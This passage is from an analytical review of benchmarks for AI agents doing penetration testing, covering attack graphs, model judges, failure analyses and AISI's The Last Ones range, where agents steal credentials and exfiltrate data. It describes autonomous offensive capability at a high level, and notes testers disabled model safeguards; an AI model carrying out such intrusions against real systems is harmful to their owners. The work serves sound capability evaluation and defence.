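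They also had to translate steps that people had carried out with graphical tools into text, because the agents under test worked only with text. Where a write-up's author had noticed an upload form on a web page, the graph has a text command that fetches the page and a check that its code contains the form. Where the author had used a graphical program to intercept and change web requests, the graph has equivalent requests written as text. The team kept only translations that worked on the live machines. Noticing a form on a page and finding it in code may still differ in difficulty. Schlör and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may make it harder to compare people with models.

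Schlör and colleagues count 278 alternatives across the 112 steps. They asked a language model to suggest more, but it often offered trivial substitutes or invented results that the commands wouldn't produce. A person or program therefore still has to try new alternatives on the machine before they are added.

### What the agent predicts, and what counts as a match

In BraceGreen's graph test, the agent predicts the next step of the attack and doesn't carry it out. (The team also built a system for live attacks.) The evaluator can ask for any of three things:

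- **The command:** what the agent would run next.
- **The goal:** what the next step should achieve, with no need to say how.
- **The anticipated result:** what information or change in the system the agent needs next.

On Victim1, for example, the first command would be a network scan, the goal would be to find open services, and the anticipated result would be a list of them.

One matching rule accepts any alternative listed in the graph, and the other accepts only the single path documented in the write-up. Schlör and colleagues consider the single path better suited to goals and results, because several commands can lead to the same result and an agent that predicts the result doesn't have to choose between them. For commands, the single path could penalise an agent for using a different download tool from the write-up's author, although the judge can accept a command that does the same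 job as the documented one.

Even the more generous rule wouldn't help Agent 1, because BraceGreen's alternatives are different ways to get the result of a given step, and taking over the workstation isn't another way to take over the web server. BraceGreen's graphs are still mostly single lines with alternatives attached. Schlör and colleagues plan to add more detailed dependencies so that an agent can complete independent steps in any valid order, which would be closer to an attack graph.

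They tested GPT-5.1 in all three modes, and it completed none of the seven machines from start to finish.

| What GPT-5.1 predicted | Average partial-credit score |
|---|---|
| Goal | 0.72 |
| Anticipated result | 0.62 |
| Command | 0.60 |

Schlör and colleagues conclude that the agent plans better than it executes. That is plausible, but the modes also differ in how easily the agent can match the reference. "Find the open services" is a sensible first goal on almost any machine, while a command has to fit the particular target. Some of the gap could therefore come from the scoring. The command mode also doesn't test execution directly, because the agent never runs the command or sees an error message. Schlör and colleagues don't say which matching rule produced these scores.

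### Giving the agent the correct answer

BraceGreen allows the agent several attempts at each step, with feedback. When the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts, the system gives it the correct answer and moves on to the next step.

This lets the evaluator test every step, even if the agent would get stuck at the first one in a live attack. Yang and colleagues did much the same in *PentestEval*.

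But the score no longer measures how far the agent would have got alone. Suppose an agent can't find a way into the invented company's web server. In a live attack on Route A, it scores 0 out of 3. In a test like BraceGreen, the system reports that the agent now controls the web server, and the agent may then correctly predict the search for credentials and the database login, scoring 2 out of 3.

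The answers also bring the agent back to the documented route. Agent 1 would probably name the workstation as its first target and get no credit. The system would then tell it about the web server, so it might match the other two steps of Route A. It would then score 2 out of 3 for a route it hadn't chosen, and the evaluator would never learn that the agent's own choice led to the database.

Completing none of the seven machines is also less damning than it sounds. If an agent had a 60% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 steps of an average machine right only about once in 3,500 runs:

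$$0.6^{16} \approx 0.0003$$

Schlör and colleagues take the result of the prediction test to mean that even capable models need a lot of improvement to solve these challenges alone. The test is weak evidence for that, because an agent in a live attack can read error messages, go back and try something else. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench also suggests otherwise, although Cybench uses different challenges.

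### How reliable is the model judge?

Software can check a flag or a fixed answer. Otherwise, a person or a model has to decide whether a messy log matches an entry in the reference. Model judges are cheap, but their errors directly affect the agent's score.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues provide the best evidence on automatic scoring because they compared model judges with human raters on the same runs. Two of four human raters labelled each of 60 runs with the checkpoints the agent had reached. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78. For the automatic labels, one model summarised the log and another judged the summary. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, close to the raters' agreement with each other.

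The summary turned out to matter enormously. Here are the results for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three different models writing the summaries:

| Model that wrote the summary | Judge's agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 |

All four judges that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested did worse than chance when working from Grok's summaries. They suspect that weak summaries erase or distort evidence. Losing evidence alone would tend to push kappa towards zero, so the negative values suggest that the summaries were also misleading or that something else went wrong in the process. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, since it is the best result from twelve combinations tested on the same runs.

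Caldwell and colleagues gave the judge tools to search the full log instead of summaries. They tested their judges on three attacks by a GPT-4.1 agent against a practice network of five machines. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human expert 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected requirements, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

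Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score was 0.86 on objectives but only 0.50 on stealth and related matters, a large weakness that the average doesn't show. GPT-4.1 did worse on objectives (0.78) but much better on stealth (0.88). An evaluator who chose a judge by its overall score could pick one that can't detect whether an agent was careful.

Some judges had to confirm that the agent had left a forbidden account alone, but they checked only a handful of its actions and passed it without reading the other hundred or more. In some runs the agent had attacked that account. Other judges confused two kinds of password attack, only one of which the rules prohibited. Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning too little when the question was whether it had repeated scans. More precise wording of the requirements fixed the last two kinds of error, so some of the errors came from badly written requirements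 rather than poor judgement.

Caldwell and colleagues also had each judge grade every run five times. Because the grades were mostly consistent, they concluded that taking a majority vote would add little. A judge can be consistently wrong, though, so repeated grading doesn't replace a comparison with human graders. They report no disagreements between similarly skilled human graders, but these experts had helped write the rubric, and someone new to it might have disagreed more.

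BraceGreen's judge, GPT-5.1, has been checked less. It is set to give nearly the same answer every time and judges each prediction once. The criteria are whether the prediction has the same goal as a listed answer, uses equivalent methods, would produce similar results and is about the right size for a step. Schlör and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet systematically compared its decisions with those of human experts.

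Schlör and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as both the agent and the judge. If the model is wrong about what a command will do, it could make the mistake as the agent and then approve it as the judge. Running both commands and comparing their results would catch this, and they suggest it as a future improvement.

Gioacchini and colleagues let people correct the judge in *AutoPenBench*, but their description of the method doesn't include how often the judge was wrong. Correcting every judgment by hand would also lose most of the time saved by using a model. Al-Kaswan's raters took several hours to label a run at first and just under an hour with practice, while the models took a few minutes.

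### How big is a step?

Even a perfect judge would give different scores depending on how the experts divided the attack. *AutoPenBench*, for example, divides each task into both command milestones and broader stages. In one simple task, the agent has to find a machine, log in, gain full control and read the flag. The task has eight command milestones and six stages. An agent that logs in but then gets stuck has reached four milestones and two stages, so it scores 50% by milestones and 33% by stages.

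The difference can be larger on other tasks. For one attack on a database, the shortest solution that Gioacchini and colleagues list takes 16 commands, which they group into eight milestones and four stages. The attack itself doesn't determine which count is right. If an expert divides the early scanning into many small steps, every agent that can run a scan looks more capable.

Schlör and colleagues recognise that experts might divide the same attack into different steps, and BraceGreen partly corrects for this. If the judge decides that a prediction covers only part of a step, the system asks the agent to continue, sometimes with a hint, until the judge can tell whether the agent will complete the step. An agent therefore doesn't fail just because it works in smaller steps than the write-up's author. This doesn't help an agent that covers two steps at once, unless the graph marks one of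 them as optional.

High agreement between raters doesn't settle the question of size either, because Al-Kaswan's raters all worked from the same list of checkpoints.

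## What have these comparisons shown about where agents go wrong?

On networks of many machines, agents have spent much of their effort on work that led nowhere and have often made mistakes in the commands that could have helped. The most detailed evidence comes from *Incalmo*, which Singer and colleagues first posted in January 2025 and have since revised. Its figures are hard to interpret, because an agent without a map of the network has to try some things that lead nowhere.

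### Ten networks, each with a worked solution

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks, and used ten of them to analyse failures. One is the Equifax replica, and another is based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. Others have more generic layouts, such as a chain in which each machine holds the login details for another.

The researchers tested four existing scaffolds, usually with five runs per network. In the best one, the model issued commands directly, guided by a prompt they wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. With Claude Sonnet 4, this scaffold stole data from one of the databases in the Equifax replica. With either Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stole some of the data on a chain network. No other combination captured anything of value on the ten networks.

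A pass-or-fail score would therefore give nearly every run a zero. To learn more from the logs, the researchers wrote a minimal working attack for each network by hand and stored the output of every command. An agent got credit for a task if keywords from that task's stored output appeared in its log. The researchers also read the logs themselves, since an agent might complete a task in a way that produces different output.

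The best scaffold completed between 1% and 30% of the reference tasks, depending on the network and the model. The low scores partly reflect the size of the networks. The Equifax replica has 246 tasks, or about five for each of its 48 databases. If each database takes exactly five, that leaves only six tasks that come before them. An agent that broke in, found the credentials and emptied one database would have done every kind of work the attack requires but completed only 11 of the 246 tasks, or about 4%.

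### Commands or tasks?

The other two figures describe mistakes. Between 47% and 90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant to the reference attack, and between 6% and 41% were carried out incorrectly. Both figures come from only two of the ten networks, the Equifax replica and a chain. Sorting the logs took a lot of manual work, so Singer and colleagues chose the networks where the agents had done best.

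They use the words "command" and "task" almost interchangeably for these figures, but the appendix makes the unit fairly clear. It treats a command as a function

$$c : (h, n, p) \mapsto o$$

where $h$ is the machine on which the agent runs it, $n$ is its name, $p$ is its settings and $o$ is its output. An entry in the log is irrelevant if its name and machine don't appear in any command of the reference attack. Of the remaining entries, one is correct if it has the right settings and no syntax errors. Both figures therefore count something close to single commands, whereas the 1–30% figure counts tasks, each of which can take several commands. The wording also leaves unclear what happens to the right kind of command on the wrong machine.

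An earlier version of the paper also defines the 6–41% range inconsistently. The main text gives it as a share of the relevant commands, while a caption gives it as a share of all commands. If 50 of an agent's 100 commands were relevant and the error figure was 40%, the agent would have made 20 errors and got 30 relevant commands right by the main text's definition, but made 40 errors and got only 10 right by the caption's. The main text is probably correct, because the procedure in the appendix starts from the relevant commands.

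### What the reference made visible

In some runs, an agent scanned a machine with the wrong settings, missed a weakness, and abandoned that machine to try other things. Comparing these runs with the expert attack graph shows that the agent was at the right machine and missed the way in because of a single wrong setting. Someone who read only the failed run would see a scan that found nothing and a sensible decision to move on.

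This example also shows that the two kinds of failure aren't independent. One bad scan can lead an agent to run dozens of irrelevant commands, and a count of commands will then make the problem look like poor direction when it began with poor execution. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the agents spent their effort than of what caused the failures.

Singer and colleagues also found that the agents used fragile methods to control the machines they had already captured, and that the agents' working memory filled up with old output as the attack went on. They don't give rates for either problem.

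### Was the irrelevant work unreasonable?

The irrelevant commands included attempts to guess passwords, find badly configured files and attack services that had no usable weakness. Professional testers do all of these things on an unfamiliar network.

In the Equifax replica, for example, the database credentials are on one of the two web servers, chosen at random, so even an expert would start with the wrong one half the time. A minimal reference attack doesn't need to include the server without the credentials, so the rule could mark much of the work there as irrelevant. Singer and colleagues did check by hand that the commands they marked as irrelevant weren't part of some other solution, but that check doesn't exempt commands an agent ran while looking for a solution that turned out not to exist.

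Other irrelevant work is much harder to defend. Anthropic describes a run on the same network in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own attacking machine for passwords, decided that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without scanning the target. The rule in *Incalmo* could give this the same label as a reasonable guess about a web server.

Separating the two requires knowing how much of a professional's work on an unfamiliar network would get the same label. An agent at 47% would be exploring about as efficiently as a person if the professional's figure were 40%, but wandering if it were 10%. An expert would be unlikely to reach 90%, so figures at the top of the agents' range probably do indicate a real problem, while those at the bottom are hard to interpret.

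### Planning, execution and the scaffold

Singer and colleagues then changed the scaffold so that the model chose from a few broad tasks and other software carried them out. The new system captured at least one key asset on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier scaffold with the same model did so on 3. The diagnosis therefore concerned the whole system, not just the model, although Anthropic, which took part in the research, noted that the team had built some of the tools with these test networks in mind.

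In a smaller experiment on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack and also took over some of the work that the software had been doing. It succeeded on none of the networks when it did all five kinds of task, but on all three when it did only the task of moving to a new machine. Singer and colleagues considered the model promising at moving between machines, scanning, gaining higher privileges and copying data out, but did not include the fifth task, searching a captured machine for useful information. The limit of ten interactions per task may have hurt the model's results, but the pattern suggests that an attack can survive errors in one stage and still fail when every stage has them.

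The new system's remaining failures were mostly in planning. On the three networks where it captured nothing, an attacker had to scan from outside and then again from inside, and the model didn't seem to account for the two scans giving different results. On other networks, it captured one asset and stopped, although it could have queried the software for other paths.

Nobody was defending any of these networks, so the list of failures doesn't include getting caught, which a professional's list surely would.

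Newer models have overtaken those analysed in *Incalmo*, so its percentages describe how agents failed in 2025 rather than what current agents can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax replica without the special toolkit, it completed the attack in two of five runs. It recognised the weakness in the web server immediately and wrote its own working attack. It still made no meaningful progress on five of nine test networks without the toolkit, but that model is now more than a year old.

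### Sorting failures without a reference

Researchers can also classify failures by reading the logs without comparing them to an expert's route. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, did this for 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers sorted the runs independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Main reason for the failure | Share of failed runs |
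|---|---|
| Missing tool or badly written command | 26% |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found earlier | 18% |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Wrong balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Completed separate stages but couldn't join them up | 12% |

Deng and colleagues group the top two rows as gaps in capability (42%) and the other four as failures of planning and memory (58%). The split depended heavily on the length of the attack. On web challenges that took one to three steps, 68% of failures were gaps in capability. On a network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% were failures of planning and memory. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, in which models did worst at choosing what to attack next.

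The 58% is not directly comparable with the 47–90% from *Incalmo*, because the first is a share of runs and the second a share of commands. A run can consist almost entirely of irrelevant commands and still belong in the top row of the table if the agent had the right idea early on but lacked the tool to carry it out.

Judging an agent's log without a reference also relies on assumptions. To say that the agent committed too early and missed an easier alternative, the reader has to know that an easier alternative existed, and that knowledge is a kind of reference even if nobody has written it down.

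Deng and colleagues also tested their categories by trying to fix the failures, which is better evidence than the sorting alone. Supplying missing tool instructions raised one system's success on the web challenges from 27% to 38%. Giving agents a running estimate of the difficulty of each line of attack reduced the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability failures unchanged. The researchers were developing their own agent around that idea, so an independent repeat would be useful.

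### What a skilled tester would have done

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead compared the agent's decisions with those a skilled tester would typically have made with the same information. This avoids penalising an agent for not having the map. But they relied on their own professional judgement, without a formal graph or a tester attacking the network for comparison.

Researchers at the Singapore Armed Forces wanted AI to help write attacks for a national cyber defence exercise, for which experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths. They tried two existing agents on the exercise's 46-machine network. Cochise was designed for attacks on several machines, and OpenHands is a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours, which ended when the infrastructure failed, so longer runs might have gone further.

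Both agents surveyed the network well. Cochise never broke in, while OpenHands broke in every time but never moved on to a second machine.

Tung and colleagues found three ways the agents' decisions differed from an expert's. The agents made assumptions where an expert would run a test. For example, Cochise ruled out one possible attack because the software version looked wrong. The agents also searched too narrowly. Cochise kept working on minor weaknesses on the web server when it could have looked at other machines. Finally, the agents reacted to problems they could have prevented. OpenHands lost its connection to the captured machine eight times, and each time it broke in again and resumed exploring without first stabilizing the connection.

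Tung and colleagues' complaint about narrow searching is hard to reconcile with the results from *Incalmo*. They wanted OpenHands to scan more of the internal network, but many of those scans would have found nothing, and a minimal reference attack wouldn't include them. A scan they considered good practice could therefore count as irrelevant when compared with the reference attack. Deng and colleagues found that some agents committed too early and others kept surveying without attacking, but a count of irrelevant commands doesn't show which mistake an agent made.

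Tung and colleagues blamed the agent's choices whenever they judged that a human would have succeeded, but they did not test this with a human. They call the attack that Cochise rejected "potentially working", so testing it might not have changed anything. They present this part of the work as a way to find design gaps, not as a rigorous evaluation.

Even so, it suggests that both the kinds and the rates of failure change as models improve. Forgetting earlier findings was the second most common failure in the table above, but Tung and colleagues saw both agents keep track of what they had learned through a long survey, and suspect that this older limitation may no longer apply.

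### Equal as training, unequal as attacks

Tung and colleagues then built AEGIS, which has administrator access to every machine on the network. It tries each possible break-in separately, makes an attack graph from those that work, and searches for a route by carrying out the attacks. It reached the server that controls the network's accounts. Knowing the network clearly helped, but AEGIS also used a different scaffold and a different model, Kimi K2, so the improvement can't all be attributed to that knowledge.

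In the exercise, six teams of defenders each faced two attacks written by people and one generated by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, they rated each attack on a seven-point scale. The analysis included 75 of the 129 people who had faced a generated attack.

Tung and colleagues measured the gap between the ratings as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings:

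$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

They decided to call the attacks equivalent if the whole 90% interval lay between −0.50 and 0.50, where 0.50 is about half a point on the scale.

| What the defenders rated | Cohen's $d$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much they felt they learned | −0.026 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Challenge | −0.015 | −0.24 to 0.21 |
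| Engagement | 0.040 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | −0.032 | −0.26 to 0.20 |

All four results pass easily, and the intervals are narrow enough to make a large difference in the average ratings unlikely. The results aren't independent, though, because people who rated an attack highly on one quality usually rated it highly on the others. Individuals also tended to rate all three attacks alike. Between 76% and 83% of the variation in ratings was between people, so the questionnaire may not have been very sensitive to any differences between attacks.

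The attacks AEGIS generated took over three and four machines, while the human-written ones took over 11 and 28. The human-written attacks also included ways to keep access to captured machines, which AEGIS's did not. AEGIS's attacks depended on published software flaws, whereas one of the human-written attacks used none and relied instead on weaknesses in how the network's systems worked. AEGIS also needed some human help to avoid detection, and the researchers chose which of its attacks to use.

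The defenders judged how useful it had been to investigate the traces an attack left behind. They did not directly rate the attacker's skill. Tung and colleagues point out that even a perfectly realistic attack may make a poor exercise if it is too stealthy to leave the defenders enough to analyse.

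## What does counting steps along a planned route measure?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a much simpler baseline than an attack graph. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, contains a route that the designers deliberately built and divided into 32 steps. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes. AISI has used the network to test models released since August 2024, so its results are one of the longer records of how far agents get.

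### The route through The Last Ones

The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential attack. The agent surveys the network, attacks web services, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. It then takes software apart to see how it works and breaks into a command-and-control system, which directs other machines remotely. Near the end, it tampers with the system the company uses to build and release software, and finally copies data out.

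AISI also marks nine milestones on its charts, but the score counts steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the milestones as running from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

AISI moved to this kind of test because capture-the-flag puzzles had become too limited. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the networks in these puzzles are usually flat, meaning every machine can reach every other, and contain few false leads. Software can generate larger networks, but Ghanem wanted clues that made sense across the whole network, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part is laid out. Such clues are hard to create unless somebody designs the network as a whole.

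The security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build the ranges. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes AISI's thanks for the firm's expertise.

The time a human expert would need to complete the route is less settled than the steps. In March 2026, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) estimated 14 hours for all 32 steps. A month later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* put the figure at 20 hours and gave no reason for the change. Both figures are estimates, not measured times.

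### From 1.7 steps to a finished attack

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models on The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. They compared the models at fixed token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write during a run. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. The best single run by any model reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three, but these models were still the first to complete any of those steps reliably.

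In April, AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, each with 100 million tokens. It could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range.

That changed within weeks, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The two versions share a name, and the research organisation Epoch AI found that people had confused their results.

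The next results were for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on AISI's cyber tests. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten.

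| Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs | Token limit | Average steps | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-4o | 10 | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| April | Mythos Preview, early version | 10 | 100 million | 22 | 3 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 100 million | Not stated | 6 |
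| May | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 million | Not stated | 3 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 10 | 100 million | 11 | None reported |
| July | Kimi K3 | 10 | 100 million | 17 | 1 |

The numbers of runs in the March rows come from AISI's April chart, which includes the same two models.

CAISI added that four unnamed closed models had already finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI disabled the safeguards on the American models, so the figures measure the models' capabilities rather than how the public versions would behave.

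Ten runs are enough to separate GPT-4o from Mythos Preview, but not to make finer distinctions. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as 3 finishes in ten against 6 would appear by luck more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence that the newer version is stronger. One finish in ten runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate from under 1% to about 44%.

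### Sixty-nine per cent of the steps, 43% of the time

A step is a poor unit of work because some steps take longer than others. In the 22-step run from March, the agent completed 69% of the 32 steps, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole route, or 43%.

The second percentage is a weighted average like the one in *PentestJudge*, with each step weighted by the time an expert would need for it. If every step took equally long, the result would be the same as counting steps.

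On The Last Ones, the answers differ because the slow steps come late. An expert takes about 16 minutes on average for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. TechInformed notes that later steps need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge.

Equal gains in steps can represent very different amounts of work. At 16 minutes a step, the rise from GPT-4o's 1.7 steps to Opus 4.6's 9.8 represents about 2.2 hours of expert work, while getting from step 22 to the end represents 8 hours. On a chart of step counts, the first gain looks almost as large as the second.

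The weighting depends on the accuracy of the time estimates, and the change from 14 to 20 hours could alter the 43% substantially. The 22-step run covered 6 of 20 hours (30%) if all six extra hours belong to the last ten steps, and 12 of 20 (60%) if they all belong to the first 22. The step count would be 69% in either case, which is one practical reason to keep reporting it.

Expert time also doesn't measure how hard a step is for an AI model. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard. Expert hours are more useful for estimating how much skilled labour an agent could replace, which is closer to the attack cost that Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to track.

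### Where the runs stopped

In March, 22 steps was the best run by any model. In April, it was Mythos Preview's average. The March run stopped ten steps from the end, but three of Mythos Preview's ten runs finished, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps:

$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 17.7$$

It's possible that none of the ten runs stopped at step 22.

The average step count also hides some of the work done. If the seven unfinished runs all stopped within the first 22 steps, where each step represents about 16 minutes of work, they would each have covered a little under 5 hours of the estimated 14. The finished runs covered all 14 hours, so the average would be about 7.6 hours, compared with 6 hours for the March run, even though both count as 22 steps.

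Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6. By the same calculation, if one run reached step 32, the other nine averaged only about 15, slightly below Opus 4.6, so the lead comes from a single successful run. That run matters a great deal for judging whether the model can ever finish, but much less for judging how far it usually gets.

AISI's charts shade the area between the best and worst runs. This shows the extremes, but not whether the other runs all stopped at the same obstacle or at different points along the route.

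GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of steps doesn't show whether a model that stalls lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. An evaluator has to read the logs to find out, as Singer and colleagues did for their networks.

When steps have a fixed order, getting stuck early can also hide an agent's ability at later steps. On the Cooling Tower range, the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections before it could show much about how well it attacks industrial systems. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at this.

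### What more tokens buy

A step count means little without the token budget. Folkerts and colleagues found that performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, so multiplying the tokens by ten added about the same number of steps each time:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

For Opus 4.6, the average rose from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to 16 at 100 million. That makes $b$ about 6, so doubling the token budget adds about two steps without requiring any extra expertise from the operator.

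The line can't continue past step 32, where the route ends. Its shape also depends on whether progress is measured in steps or in expert hours. If each tenfold increase adds six steps, and the later steps take an expert longer, each increase adds more hours of expert work than the one before.

The token budget can also change how models rank. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, so it could have ranked first in a test that stopped early. With 100 million tokens, it got no further than step 11 on average and finished well behind Opus 4.6.

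In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on seven benchmarks. One was The Last Ones, on which they ran each model five times with up to 100 million tokens per run. They found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a small fixed budget can make progress between generations look slower than it is. They recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets.

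The March comparison between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 is open to this objection because it used only 10 million tokens. AISI's chart has no results for GPT-4o beyond that point, so it can't show how much wider the gap would be at 100 million.

The averages for some other models can also mislead, because they include fewer runs at higher token counts. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. If those 5 runs happened to go better than the others, the average would jump at 10 million tokens even though the model was no more capable. AISI marks this point on its chart with a dashed line.

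### The case for a planted route

With a fixed route, evaluators can repeat the same test for years. AISI could give a 2026 model the task that GPT-4o had faced and compare the scores directly. Repeating the test is also fairly cheap. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so ten runs cost about $850.

McFadyen and colleagues report that software checks progress through the steps, which also avoids some of the difficulties with model judges. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task, but gets no signal when it completes a step. Unlike BraceGreen, the evaluation doesn't give the agent the answer when it gets stuck, so the score measures how far the agent got alone.

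Partial credit also mattered because a pass-or-fail test would have given every model in the March study a zero. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps would not have shown up, and results on this range would have given no warning of the first finish in April.

### What the route leaves out

The designers guarantee that a route exists, whereas an attacker on a real network may follow a promising series of weaknesses that leads nowhere. Ghanem described attacking a company as open-ended and exploratory, and criticised training ranges that test one weakness and do little to confuse the player. The Last Ones is far larger than those ranges, but its score still counts only progress along the planned route.

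Nobody defends the network, and the agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. An agent that scans every machine as noisily as possible gets the same score as one that leaves hardly a trace, if both complete the same steps. On a defended network, the noisy agent might lose its access at step 3.

AISI knew about this gap before it published any of these results. In the 2025 talk, Ghanem said avoiding detection was "probably the first thing that I want to check" when assessing this kind of risk. AISI planned to add monitoring tools to the ranges, but The Last Ones had none in the tests it published the following year.

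AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once it had access and someone had directed it to attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The step count can't be used to estimate how much difference better defences would make, because none of the 32 steps involves getting past a person trying to stop the attack.

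### After the first finish

A range becomes less informative once models can complete it. The strongest American models average 28.5 of 32 steps, so a better model can gain only 3.5 more. Two models that finish every run will both score 32, even if one could handle a far harder network.

Some differences between models remain visible for a while. A model that finishes 7 runs in 10 is probably more reliable than one that finishes 1 in 10, although ten runs are too few to distinguish 7 from 6. Unfinished runs are also informative. If the models that averaged 28.5 steps are the two that finished six and seven times, their failed runs stopped at about step 22 on average, just before the stretch that takes an expert longest. Models with the same score can also differ in how many tokens they need to finish.

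AISI has already dealt with this problem on its shorter tasks by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. The limit makes the models comparable again, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. A similar limit on The Last Ones would spread out the scores by measuring efficiency, but the scores would be a weaker guide to what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

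In April, AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon stop showing differences between the best models. It has since built harder ranges, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted route.

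## What happens when an agent finds a route the experts did not draw?

A reference graph contains only the routes that the experts built or thought of. An agent whose route poorly matches the graph may have failed, found a sound route that nobody drew, or benefited from a mistake in the test setup.

Suppose three more agents attack the invented company. Agent 3 takes over the staff workstation and gets stuck. Agent 4 finds a forgotten backup server, which is on neither route, and reads the database from there. Agent 5 reads the database straight away, because whoever set up the test mistakenly left it open to the attacker's machine. The evaluator uses the more generous rule and scores each agent by its best match with Route A or Route B.

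| Agent | States reached | Best match (Route B) | Customer data read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | Workstation | 1/2 | No |
| Agent 4 | Backup server, database | 1/2 | Yes |
| Agent 5 | Database | 1/2 | Yes |

All three get the same score. Checking the goal separates Agent 3 from the others, but to tell Agent 4 from Agent 5, somebody has to read the logs and know how the network was supposed to work.

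Even then, the right verdict on Agent 5 depends on the purpose of the test. Real companies also leave databases open by mistake, so Agent 5 found a genuine weakness if the test is meant to show how agents attack realistic networks. The run provides no evidence either way if the test is meant to show whether agents can get past the web server's defences.

### A route the owners had missed

Experts can overlook a route even on a system they run. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used AI models to look for weaknesses in AISI's own research platform. They worked on a separate staging copy with no real data. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

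The team found one serious misconfiguration both with an agent working alone and with a model whose every action a security researcher approved. Exploiting it took five steps, which together let an ordinary user access other users' data. AISI's engineers considered the route "comprehensible but unintuitive", and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens.

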